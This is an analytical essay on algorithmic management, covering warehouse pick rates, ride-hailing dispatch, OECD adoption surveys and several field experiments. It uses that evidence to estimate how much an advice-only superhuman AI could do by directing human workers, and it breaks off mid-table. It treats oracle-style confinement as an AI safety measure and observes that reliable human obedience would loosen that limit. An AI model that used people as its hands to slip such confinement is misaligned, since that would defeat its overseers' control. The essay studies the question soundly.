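# Algorithmic management as evidence on human labour directed by machines

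## How software directs workers, and what this could say about a superhuman advisor

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job: assigning work, giving instructions, and monitoring, evaluating, rewarding and dismissing workers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) named the practice in *Working with Machines*, after interviewing 21 ride-hailing drivers for Uber and Lyft. Wu (2026), in *The New Architecture of Control*, credits them with the first use of the term in the scholarly literature. Lee and colleagues noted that software already allocated or evaluated the work of warehouse workers, subway engineers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers.

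These workplaces also bear on a question about advanced AI. Suppose an AI could plan better than any person but had no robots and could act only by giving people advice to carry out. How much could people do under its instructions? Nobody has such an AI to test, but software has directed pickers and drivers for years. What happened to their output, obedience and health is the closest evidence available.

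Software can perform any of five managerial functions without the others. Assigning means deciding who gets which job, and instructing means deciding what the worker does next and how. These two make up machine direction, the part of algorithmic management that most resembles advice from an AI. Monitoring means collecting data on the work as it happens, evaluating means turning that data into a score, and sanctioning means acting on the score, with consequences ranging from a bonus to the loss of the job.

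In their review of the literature on algorithms at work, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) use a coarser division into direction (recommending and restricting), evaluation (recording and rating) and discipline (replacing and rewarding). The distinction between recommending and restricting matters for an advisor. A navigation app recommends when it suggests a turn, while a scanner restricts when it does not move on to the next item until the worker has scanned the right shelf. With the scanner, the worker's opinion of the instruction makes little difference.

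### A warehouse order

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, reconstructed how this works in Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses that ship its orders. They drew on two years of research in workers' online communities and on interviews with 16 workers at 16 sites in twelve US states. Because they worked from outside the warehouses, they describe the system as workers understood it, which may differ in places from the one Amazon's engineers built.

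A picker, who fetches items from the shelves, begins by scanning the barcode on her badge. This logs her in and ties every later scan to her name. The software assigns her customers' orders as a pick path, a sequence of items and locations. The screen shows the next item. In the version one picker described, she scans the tote (the bin she is filling), then the location, then the item, and the next instruction appears.

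Each scan records the time and updates the inventory, so that the company can look up what left which shelf and who took it. The system computes the time between scans, which workers call "scan to scan", and uses it to calculate a pick rate in units per hour. Cheon and Erickson gathered from the online discussions that the standard for a new picker is over 200 units an hour and that Amazon expects 420 in peak season. That leaves less than 18 seconds per item at the standard rate and less than nine in peak season, including walking and reaching. Workers can watch their own rate change on the screen all day.

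If a worker scans nothing for a few minutes (workers' accounts range from two to five), the system records "time off task" and a manager asks for an explanation. The manager can clear the record if, for example, the conveyor stopped or the scanner logged the worker out in the middle of a pick. Otherwise, the manager may give a verbal warning and may escalate it. One worker put the threshold for instant dismissal at two hours of recorded time off task. Another said the software reassigns a path to somebody else after it has gone unpicked for about five minutes.

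So people still do more than the physical work. Managers decide which gaps to forgive and edit the records, and some workers say managers do this to make their own figures look better. A good deal of work also leaves no scans. Restocking stations, clearing empty totes and training newcomers count as "indirect" labour, which somebody has to enter by hand. One worker who trained others said that the computer showed her as doing nothing. The system tracks picking and packing second by second, but its records of other work in the building come mostly from what people type in.

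### A ride request

Ride-hailing has a similar loop with fewer managers in it. Lee and colleagues described the version that Uber and Lyft ran in 2014.

When a passenger requested a ride in the Uber app, the software selected a driver. Uber said it chose the closest one, but drivers found that ratings and time logged in could matter too. The driver's phone then showed the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, and the driver had 15 seconds to accept. Drivers could not refuse a trip outright. They had to let the time run out, and the app then waited for the next request. One driver complained that the map was zoomed in so closely that anyone new to the area could not work out in time whether they wanted to go there.

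When a driver accepted a ride, the app notified the passenger and the driver set off. The software controlled the driver's route less tightly than it controlled the matching of drivers with passengers. Lyft told passengers to consider how well the driver had navigated when giving a rating, which suggests that drivers were still responsible for their routes. Between trips, both apps recommended areas by shading the parts of the map where demand had raised fares, but drivers decided whether to go there.

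After the ride, passenger and driver rate each other out of five stars. The software also tracks each driver's acceptance rate, the share of ride requests the driver accepts. The companies sometimes guaranteed hourly pay to drivers above a certain acceptance rate. Drivers with low ratings or acceptance rates risked a review or immediate deactivation, which removes their access to the platform and is in effect a dismissal.

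A picker can at least explain a gap in her record to someone in person, whereas drivers had little direct contact with the company, and a few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of them. But drivers were independent contractors who chose when, where and how often to work, and they could switch off the app if they disliked the instructions.

### How common such systems are

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) sampled by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to make them representative.

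The managers answered questions about 15 specific uses of software. Four concern instruction, seven monitoring and four evaluation, a category in which the OECD includes rewards and sanctions. A later brief, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the adoption rates by function:

| Share of firms with at least one tool to | United States | France, Germany, Italy, Spain (average) | Japan |
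|---|---|---|---|
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD points out. It includes tools that don't use AI and software that only collects data on workers. "Instruction" covers work schedules, the allocation of activities, the assignment of clients and task instructions, so a firm that uses software only to draw up the shift rota counts as having an instruction tool. The figures also measure the share of firms, not of workers. The survey shows that some software direction is common in large parts of the economy, but it does not show that nine in ten Americans work as Amazon's pickers do.

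Depth of use varies even more than adoption. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firms used ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often used three to five and Japanese firms most often used one. The gap is widest for the more intrusive uses. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) highlighted that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, against 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. In every country, fewer firms used software to sanction poor performance than to reward good performance, with overall shares of 14% and 23% across the six countries.

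Sixty percent of the managers said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, which they attributed to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. These are managers' impressions of their own decisions, and nobody measured output. Nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools also reported at least one worry. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong (28%), followed by inability to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27% each). The managers' difficulty in following the software's logic is striking because they presumably see more of it than the workers do.

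Almost 90% of the managers said that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaint channel. TUAC was more critical, noting that although 63% of firms claimed to consult workers, the consultations mainly reached managers. Among firms that had adopted nothing, cost was the most common reason in every country. Staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States, where a lack of skills did.

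### An AI that can only advise

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) consider a safety measure for powerful AI: building an "oracle", which does not act in the world except by answering questions. A system far more intelligent than people would have great power over the future, and if its goals were flawed, confining it to answers might limit the damage. They found that even an oracle would be hard to make safe.

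Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses oracles alongside three other types of AI: genies, which carry out commands; sovereigns, which pursue open-ended aims on their own; and tools. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the calculator as a narrow oracle that already exceeds human ability. It also records Bostrom's point that an oracle could be either a tool without aims of its own or an agent that can act only through its answers.

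A superhuman advisor, as the term is used here, acts only through instructions that people carry out, but it can give them without waiting for a question. It could tell ten thousand people what to do next, check the results and revise the plan a minute later. The researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "AI-directed human labour" for a phase in which AI plans physical production and instructs the people who carry it out, and they put the possible gain at about tenfold. The size of the gain also matters for safety, because the more reliably people follow the advisor's instructions, the less it is limited by being unable to do physical work itself.

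A superhuman advisor would most plainly resemble today's systems in scale. No human foreman ever directed thousands of drivers across a city one trip at a time. The software also gives each worker individual instructions, such as a path for each picker and a separate offer for each driver, where an older kind of manager would have posted a rota and a set of rules. It measures work constantly, so it can detect within minutes, sometimes seconds, whether someone has carried out an instruction. An advisor that corrected its plans as it went would need similar measurement.

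The differences are harder to weigh, because they do not all push in the same direction.

Today's systems optimise for narrow goals, such as matching a nearby driver or shortening the interval between scans, and they miss much that an experienced supervisor would notice. One of the Amazon workers complained that the rate didn't account for large items that are hard to process. A better instructor could presumably allow for this, so in this respect the evidence probably understates what a superhuman advisor would achieve.

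These systems also explain very little. Drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed turned down distant requests that made no sense to them, since the app gave no reason for the match. But one driver didn't resent going 17 miles for a passenger, having worked out that few drivers were around and that he or she really was the closest. An advisor that gave its reasons might get more cooperation, though it might also have reasons that nobody could check in the 15 seconds a driver has to accept a request.

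The tasks are mostly routine. A warehouse pick takes seconds, and a barcode scan shows whether the worker did it right. Setting up a production line or repairing an unfamiliar machine is very different. An advisor may be able to help more with such work, because ordinary workers have less of the knowledge it requires, but it also demands manual skill and on-the-spot judgement, which instructions do not supply. It is unclear which effect is larger, and evidence from picking alone is not enough to determine this.

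The employer's power and aims also affect how closely workers follow software. A picker has to meet a set rate, and a manager can dismiss her if she doesn't, so when she follows the scanner's path she is partly obeying the firm. An oracle would have no such power unless whoever used it supplied it. High adherence in a warehouse is therefore evidence about advice backed by a threat, and may overstate how closely people would follow advice alone. It could also understate this, since workers resist some instructions precisely because the company benefits, and people might follow an advisor more willingly if it served purposes they shared.

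Allowing for those differences, evidence from present workplaces can help estimate four quantities. The first is the output gain, which is how much more the same people produce, with much the same equipment, when software directs them. Any estimate has to state what the software is being compared with, since it may replace a good manager, a bad manager or older software, or be introduced where there was no manager.

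Adherence is the share of instructions that workers carry out as given. Its effect on output depends on whether each step of the work relies on earlier ones. If a picker skips one item in twenty, roughly 95% of the items still arrive. But if a job has twenty steps that each depend on the one before, and each step has an independent 95% chance of going as instructed, the whole job goes to plan only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), unless somebody notices and repairs the slips. An adherence figure from picking or driving therefore does not apply directly to complex production. Full adherence is also not always desirable, because a worker may save the job by departing from an instruction on the basis of soft information, which people on the spot know but the system's data do not contain.

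Errors happen either because the instruction is wrong, as when the inventory lists an item on the wrong shelf, or because the worker carries out a correct instruction badly. Better planning reduces wrong instructions if the data are good, which in a warehouse depends on thousands of people scanning and counting correctly. It can reduce workers' mistakes only by making instructions clearer or easier to follow.

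The last quantity is strain over time, meaning injury, exhaustion and the rate at which people quit. A picker who manages 420 items an hour in December may not be able to do it all year, and a trial of a few weeks can record the extra output but end before the strain appears.

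## Theoretical estimates of what machine direction could add

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online analysis of growth under full automation, reports that most economists expect advanced AI to add a few percentage points to economic output at best, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine much more radical effects. Two of the radical forecasts it cites rely partly on people working under machine direction. Both are around tenfold, but they compare different groups of workers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

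### Hands for an AI coach

Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that people will have to do the physical work while AI can already do the thinking of engineers and managers but robots are still scarce. The robot industry builds hundreds of thousands of machines a year, he said, compared with more than 60 million cars. If the car industry switched to robots, it might produce a billion human-sized ones a year. Until then, people could do much more physical work than they do now, since most of them sit in offices and even factory workers are not in constant motion.

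Shulman imagines a worker with no training in the job who wears a smartphone on a headset. An AI follows what she is doing through the camera and microphone, and talks her through the motions more skilfully than any human coach. He thinks this would work because wages mostly pay for knowledge rather than movement. Even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, and an AI could do that for them.

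He bases his figure on differences in income. The world average is on the order of $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. If coaching could supply the skills that are scarce in poor countries, typical workers there would come closer to rich-country productivity, and output would rise perhaps five or ten times.

He also argues that if hand motions make up about 10% of the work people do today, a rich country that moved its office workers into manual jobs could have about ten times as many hands. He does not multiply this increase by the gain from coaching, and the "five or ten" does not include it.

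Shulman told Patel that this view was naive because it leaves out the delay in building new tools for all these workers. He also noted that some of the highest salaries go to managers, and only a certain proportion of people can be managers. He expects the phase to be short, because human hands will lose their value once there are nearly as many robots as people.

Workers' existing tools would seriously limit the gains from coaching. A coach could teach a farmer everything an agronomist knows, but she would still be working with a hoe. If coaching made every worker as useful as ten workers are now, while the machines stayed the same, output would rise about fourfold (10^0.6) in a standard textbook model where labour earns 60% of income and output rises with labour to the power 0.6. A fivefold improvement in workers would raise output about 2.6-fold. Even these estimates may be too high in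 the short run, because ten workers' worth of skill adds little at a single lathe.

Incomes are also a poor measure of what people physically produce. A barber in a rich country cuts little more hair in an hour than a barber in a poor one, but he earns far more because his customers are richer and he could have taken a better-paid job. Coaching cannot close that part of the gap. Turning Shulman's comparison into an estimate would require breaking the income gap down into skill, equipment and prices, which he did not attempt in the interview.

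### Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) made the idea more explicit in *The Industrial Explosion*. They published the estimate through Forethought, a research organisation, as a rough note for feedback, and warned that they had less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

In their account, manual workers wear phones or other sensors, which an AI uses to watch and advise each worker in real time. It uses the same data to improve processes across whole factories, and it coordinates large projects by tracking what everybody does and adjusting the plan. Because this needs no progress in robotics, they expect it to come before fully automated factories. How fast it spreads would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. Forethought has kept the idea. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still treat AI-directed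 human labour as the first of three phases, before self-replicating machines and atomically precise manufacturing.

The estimate multiplies three factors:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the mean |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations multiplies it by 1.7 to 3.7 |
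| More manual workers | about 2x | Davidson and Hadshar's judgement |

The product is 12, which they give as about 10. If the ends of the ranges replace the rounded figures, the product is between 5.4 and 14, or between 2.7 and 7 without the twofold increase in workers.

Unlike Shulman, the two authors compare workers who do similar jobs in the same country. Some readers of their note thought this too cautious, since the gap between a farm hand in a poor country and a surgeon in a rich one is much larger. An AI-run company could perhaps hire cheap, unskilled workers in India and make them highly productive. The two authors agreed that their figures suit the United States better than poorer countries, but added that something other than workers' ability may limit output in those countries.

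They also don't claim that such a phase would be good for people. Higher productivity might come with less freedom. They don't consider any of the phases inevitable.

### Matching the best workers

The figure for workers is based on studies of how much output varies between workers within a firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. Davidson and Hadshar assume that output is normally distributed, so a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the mean (1 + 3 × 0.2). A similar study gives 1.9. They round up to 2, partly because AI might help people exceed today's best performance.

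Only about one worker in 740 is three standard deviations or more above average on a normal distribution, which is the 99.87th percentile (the note has the 99.97th). If coaching instead raised the average worker by one standard deviation, which would put them above about five-sixths of today's workers, output would rise by 20% to 30%. Two standard deviations would raise it by 40% to 60%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much coaching can improve an ordinary worker, and a study of existing differences between workers cannot show that. In discussion of the note, its authors conceded that it was unclear whether instruction alone could bring workers up to the level of the best. They also doubted that people who are unproductive today would reach the top 0.1% even with ideal coaching.

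They also cite the wages of American labourers, which range from $13 to $26 an hour. The top wage is twice the bottom one, but the relevant comparison is between the top and the average. If the average lies halfway, the best-paid labourers earn only a third more than the average, and some of that difference presumably reflects local living costs, danger or a union contract.

Others argued that assuming a normal distribution understates the spread in performance. Counting the dishes a cook prepares hides differences in quality, and measures closer to final outcomes, such as profit, tend to have a few extreme performers. The same dispute appears in *how much does performance differ between people*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter bets that output in many jobs follows a log-normal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, and that researchers could not have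 detected the difference in the studies.

For the jobs in question, the choice between a normal and a log-normal distribution makes little difference. With the same means and standard deviations, a log-normal distribution puts the equivalent top worker at 1.8 to 2.3 times the mean, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for a normal one. An appendix to the Forethought note mentions a study with a far wider spread, in which a worker three standard deviations up was worth 25 times the median in dollars. But if a few workers are worth that much, it is harder to believe that they differ from everyone else only in knowing what to do next.

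The more important uncertainty is why output varies. Some workers produce more because they know a better method, which a coach could teach to others. Some are better at deciding what to do first, and machine direction ought to help most with this. Others are stronger, more dexterous or less tired, which instructions can change only slowly, through practice, or not at all. Others had an easier day, as when the software assigned a picker fewer large items. If luck of this kind accounted for half the variance, the standard deviation of lasting differences between workers would be 0.14 instead of 0.2, and the top worker would produce 1.4 times the mean rather than 1.6.

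### Matching the best firms

Better organisation is the largest factor in the estimate and the one that depends least on step-by-step instruction. Drawing on three papers, Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a firm whose productivity rose by two standard deviations would become between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive. They use two standard deviations here rather than three because AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve things like the quality of a firm's equipment. They estimate a threefold gain, which is a little above the middle of the range.

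Going down from three standard deviations to two is a sensible allowance for equipment, but the size of that allowance is a guess. Firms that rank high on output per worker may just have more machinery per worker. If the measure is revenue, a firm can also rank high because of a strong brand, a good location or little competition, which its rivals could not all copy. A restaurant on a busy square may serve twice as many people per waiter as one on a side street, and having an AI run both would not bring the square's customers to the side street.

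Multiplying 2 by 3 is right only if the two gains are independent, so the result may also include some double counting. Good firms are partly good because they hire and train good workers, so an advisor that made every worker excellent would also close part of the gap between firms.

On the other hand, a superhuman advisor could go beyond the practices of today's best firms. It might find a better layout for the plant or a product that needs half the assembly steps. The authors said in discussion that the spread could be much bigger if AI could redesign factories from scratch. This possibility is probably the best reason to take a large estimate seriously. Evidence from pickers and drivers has the least bearing on this part of the forecast, because a scanner directs work within an existing warehouse design.

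One reader of the note went through the industries where output would have to grow. Metal and chemical plants mostly run day and night already, and mines nearly do, so better-instructed workers would not add much. An AI model gave the reader an estimate that factories making finished goods run for perhaps 100 of the week's 168 hours, so longer hours could raise their output by less than 70%. The reader saw more room for gains in repair and maintenance. The reader concluded that making ten times as much of the same goods was not feasible, but that switching from cars to much more valuable products such as robots might raise the value of output tenfold. That gain would come from the choice of product, and workers might be no faster than before.

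### More people doing manual work

The last doubling comes from accountants and programmers moving into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. This raises total physical output but not output per worker, so it is a gain from reallocation rather than from machine direction. The move may still depend on machine direction, because an accountant who has never welded would need a lot of help.

Doubling the number of workers would also leave too little equipment to go around. In the estimate, twice as many workers who are each twice as good raise output fourfold. In the textbook model used above, they raise it only about 2.3 times (4^0.6) with the same machines. With the threefold gain from organisation, the total would be about sevenfold. Extra shifts would help only where machines now stand idle, for example where a night shift could use the day shift's machines.

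Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives some idea of how long such shortages would take to relieve. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to model an economy where robots can do all physical work. He finds that total production would still take several years to double, because few autonomous robots exist at the start and the machine tools to build more are scarce. Electricity production would double in about four years. He thinks the number of people working in factories might rise during the boom.

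Binder assumes American production methods of 2017 and no new technology, so he leaves out the improvements in organisation that make up much of the Forethought estimate. His result doesn't refute a tenfold gain, but it makes a quick one hard to believe unless most of it comes from using existing equipment much better.

### A bound on what instructions can save

A simple calculation, made for this reference, separates the gains an advisor could achieve by telling people what to do next from any other improvements it might make.

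Take a piece of work that now needs one hour. Let f be the fraction of the hour that better instructions could affect at all, such as time spent searching, deciding, waiting for someone who knows, or doing things in a bad order. Let r be the share of that time which the instructions would save if the worker followed all of them, and let a be adherence. The instructions save a × f × r of an hour, the work now takes 1 − afr hours, and output per hour rises by a factor of

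1/(1 − afr).

Suppose instructions could affect half the working time and save 40% of it, and workers followed 90% of them. Then afr is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.22. A firm would be delighted with 22%, but it is nowhere near tenfold, which needs afr to reach 0.9. Other values give these results:

| Time instructions can affect (f) | Share of it saved (r) | Adherence (a) | Output multiplied by |
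|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.00 |

Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The time taken by the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If half of each hour goes to lifting, walking and fastening that instructions cannot shorten, even perfect advice that workers always follow can only double output. At 90% adherence, a tenfold gain would require f and r both to equal 1, which means the work would take no time whenever the worker followed instructions.

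Shulman's figure of 10% for hand motions implies that a large gain would have to come from the time workers spend thinking. If thinking took up 90% of working time and an AI could do all of it instantly, output would rise tenfold with full adherence and about 5.3-fold with 90% adherence. But his 10% describes the whole economy, including offices. In an Amazon warehouse, the scanner already makes most of a picker's decisions, so a better instructor may be able to save very little time. An untrained person repairing an unfamiliar pump might spend most of the day working out what is wrong, so f could be high. The gain therefore depends as much on what the workers were doing before as on how capable the advisor is.

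The same arithmetic can give a much larger gain when machines also do the physical work. Binder argues that if people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could help with the remaining one. A superhuman advisor without robots doesn't free anyone from physical tasks, so people would still have to do far more than one task in 20.

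The formula assumes that a worker who ignores an instruction carries on at the old speed. This overestimates the gain from machine direction in jobs whose steps depend on one another, and underestimates it when the ignored instruction was a bad one. The adherence figure of 0.9 is only an example, and actual adherence varies with the job.

This calculation leaves out changes in the work itself. A better design can remove physical steps as well as thinking, and a new tool can shorten motions that instructions cannot. An advisor might also choose more valuable tasks, such as having a car plant make robots. If such changes multiply the value of each unit of work by d, the total gain becomes d/(1 − afr). With the example's gain of 1.22, a tenfold total gain requires d to be about 8.2. The threefold improvement that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better organisation would bring the total to about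 3.7, if none of it overlaps with the time already saved.

Dispatch is a borderline case. Software that sends a driver to a nearer passenger reduces the time spent driving empty, so the gain falls within f, even though the driver drives no differently. Some of what looks like better organisation is time saved by such instructions, and operating data can measure the saving.

### How workers might respond

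The formula treats adherence and the pace of work as fixed, but workers may change both when software starts to direct and measure their work. Economists have studied two such responses, and each leads to a prediction about workplaces under algorithmic management.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who divides her attention among several tasks when her employer can measure only some of them well. If her pay depends on the measured tasks, she will shift attention to them and do the others less well. This effect is strongest when the tasks compete for the same time. When an unmeasured task is valuable enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even though part of the job can be measured.

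Suppose a warehouse picker notices an item on the wrong shelf. Putting it back would take her 30 seconds and save the next picker two minutes of searching. The warehouse would gain 90 seconds, but her own pick rate would fall, and nothing in her record would show why. If she is close to the minimum rate, she will probably leave the item where it is. The prediction is that such systems raise the measured quantity but reduce quality, safety, training and help for colleagues. A trial that records only the pick rate would then overstate the gain.

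A better instructor could remove part of this problem by watching through a camera, crediting the 30 seconds, or telling the picker to move the item. But it would first need information about the item, which sometimes only the worker has. A reader's comment on the podcast by Davidson and MacAskill raises a related difficulty about prices. The reader argues that a superintelligence might manage the calculations that markets now perform and still struggle to find out what people privately want, such as how much they would need to be paid to drive for Uber or dig a trench. The same goes for how tired a worker is, or whether she knows a faster method. She has little reason to reveal the method if the system will respond by raising everyone's target.

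The other prediction comes from a laboratory experiment. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) gave one participant, the agent, 120 points and let him decide how many to pass to another, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to impose a minimum, which was fixed at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

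Most agents passed on less when the principal imposed a minimum. If agents were purely selfish, a minimum would always help the principal, because they would pass on nothing when free. The effect on the principal's earnings depended on the level of the minimum. A low one did the most harm, because it forced little out of the selfish agents and put off the generous ones. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the decision to impose a minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

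Passing points to a stranger differs greatly from working a ten-hour shift, and a worker who needs the job cannot withdraw effort as freely as a participant in an experiment. Still, the result suggests that a firm that controls its workers closely should lose some of the effort they would have given anyway. The loss should be largest where the software can enforce only a small part of what the job needs. It may also be smaller when software recommends than when it restricts, because a suggestion signals less distrust. That would favour an advisor whose instructions seem helpful, although a worker who receives an instruction every few seconds may not see much difference between help and control.

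If the gains from instruction are modest, even a moderate loss of effort could cancel them. In the example above, instructions raise output by 22%, but the entire gain would disappear if workers responded by working 18% slower.

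## Experiments that replace a manager with software

In Falk and Kosfeld's laboratory experiment, most participants gave less once somebody imposed a minimum on them. If workers reacted to software in the same way, replacing a manager with software would reduce their effort. A field experiment in a Chinese warehouse tested this and found that workers sped up.

### The same pick lists from a person and from a machine

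Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, followed 50 pickers for 15 days in a warehouse that served the online retailer Alibaba. The pickers earned an hourly wage and worked through lists of about 20 items. Half of them, chosen at random, received each list from a human distributor, and the other half scanned a barcode to get it on their device. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, both groups completed the lists in the same way, and an algorithm had set every list, including those the distributor handed out.

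The data covered nearly 4,500 lists. Pickers who thought a machine had assigned their work were 17.9% more productive, measured by the items on each list and the time they took. Adjusting for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the workload reduced the gap to 15.6%. These pickers also rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer. The effect lasted beyond a worker's first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain it, and it was largest among pickers who cared most about fairness.

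The same rule produced everyone's lists, so nobody had a better plan to follow. In terms of the formula 1/(1 − afr), the software saved no extra time, and the whole gain came from people working faster. The experiment therefore measures what happens when workers believe that a machine assigns their work, and does not show that machines assign work better than people do.

The experiment also leaves open whether the machine sped pickers up or the distributor slowed them down. Before the experiment, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table, but no group kept doing so during it. Pickers may have worked more slowly under the distributor because they suspected favouritism, such as saving the easy lists for friends. If so, a warehouse that switched from the pile to the barcode might gain nothing.

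The researchers acknowledge that fifty workers is a small sample. The thousands of lists add less information than the same number of independent observations would, because each picker contributed about 90 of them. If pickers' speeds vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, as output did in the study of mostly manual jobs that Davidson and Hadshar used, two random groups of 25 would often differ by 5% or 6% by chance (0.2 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.057). On that assumption, a measured gap of 15.6% is compatible with a true effect from about 5% to 27%.

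A second field experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure for this kind of work, but its size is still uncertain. In online experiments, Americans who imagined working as pickers also thought that assignment by an algorithm was fairer, though these studies didn't measure speed.

### Assigning legal cases in Peru

In Peru, an algorithm changed who got which work. The country's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, employs legal analysts to process cases against firms. They draft the charges, then a report on the firm's responsibility, and then a final decision with any fine. The agency must drop any case it doesn't finish within nine months of the charges, or up to twelve with an extension. In 2023 it hired dozens of temporary analysts to reduce a large backlog.

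Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 95 of the agency's analysts and 1,405 cases. An algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts, chosen at random, while team leaders assigned cases to the other 39. The agency first ran the algorithm for all 95, then erased the lists meant for the 39 and had the team leaders distribute those cases as they saw fit, so both groups drew on the same pool. Separately, the agency showed suggested completion dates on a random selection of cases.

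The algorithm first grouped the cases by economic sector, then divided them randomly and evenly among the analysts who covered each sector. It put the cases closest to a legal deadline at the top of each analyst's list.

The software then chose which cases each analyst should work on. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable things that will fit in a bag. Here the bag is the analyst's time. Suppose an analyst has 20 days and three cases. One takes 15 days and is worth 10 points, and the other two take 10 days each and are worth 7 and 6. If she starts with the most valuable case, she has no time for another and scores 10. The two shorter cases fit exactly and score 13.

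The program set dates for every document, then repeated the process with new shuffles, 100 in all. The agency used the version with the most cases scheduled to finish by the end of the year.

The program optimised which cases an analyst should get to and in what order, but it did very little to decide who should have them, because the shuffle had already assigned them. It allowed time for each case based on the sector and the case's complexity, regardless of who would do the work. When the agency ran the program in June, 34 of the analysts hadn't yet been hired.

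By the end of December, analysts had finished 37.8% of the cases assigned by the algorithm and 44.1% of those assigned by managers. (The paper's text gives the managers' rate as about 40%, but its tables show that this is the average for both groups.) After adjusting for differences between sectors, cases and analysts, the completion rate was 5 percentage points lower for the algorithm's cases. The two researchers had registered a prediction that the algorithm would help.

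This is moderate evidence of harm. A test that reshuffled the analysts between the groups 1,000 times found a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Without the adjustments for cases and analysts, the estimate is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. The agency cancelled seven of the 46 lists meant for the managers' group but only two of the 58 in the algorithm's group. This could have made the groups less alike, although their recorded characteristics stayed similar. The evidence against a large gain is stronger, because the 95% interval around the adjusted estimate runs from a loss of ten points to roughly zero.

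Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to soft information. From working with their analysts every day, team leaders had some idea who wrote well, who knew the earlier decisions in a sector and who was reliable under pressure. When managers assigned the work, cases given to experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to less experienced ones. Under the algorithm the difference was only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Complex cases also account for nearly all of the loss. The groups differed by less than a point on simple cases and by nine or ten points on complex ones, though this contrast too is significant only at the 10% level.

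The explanation is plausible but incomplete. After allowing for other differences, experienced analysts did not finish more of their cases on time than other analysts, so if managers' matching helped, they must have considered more than years of service. The agency also had analysts' experience on file but didn't give it to the algorithm, so experience is not soft information. Because managers had fewer analysts than usual to assign work to, they may have matched cases more carefully than they normally could.

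The same program suggested dates for some cases, but analysts were free to ignore them. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, again significant at the 10% level. The effect was about 5 points for cases that managers had assigned and almost zero for those the algorithm had assigned, although the sample is too small to rule out an equal effect in both groups. Some of the gain may also have come from analysts doing the dated cases first and finishing fewer undated ones on time.

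Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or on how often firms appealed and won. These comparisons cover only cases that got far enough to have such outcomes, so they rule out a large drop in quality among finished cases but provide little evidence about the rest.

### When software judges the work

Workers may react differently when software evaluates them than when a person does. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues paid 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes several steps and allows different strategies. Each player had three ten-minute attempts. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

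The human managers were participants who had performed especially well in a training phase. One AI applied rules about how quickly a player progressed towards the pickaxe, and another had learned from ratings that online workers gave to recorded games. In another group, human managers saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before deciding.

| Manager | Rated "advanced" | Average pay per attempt | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
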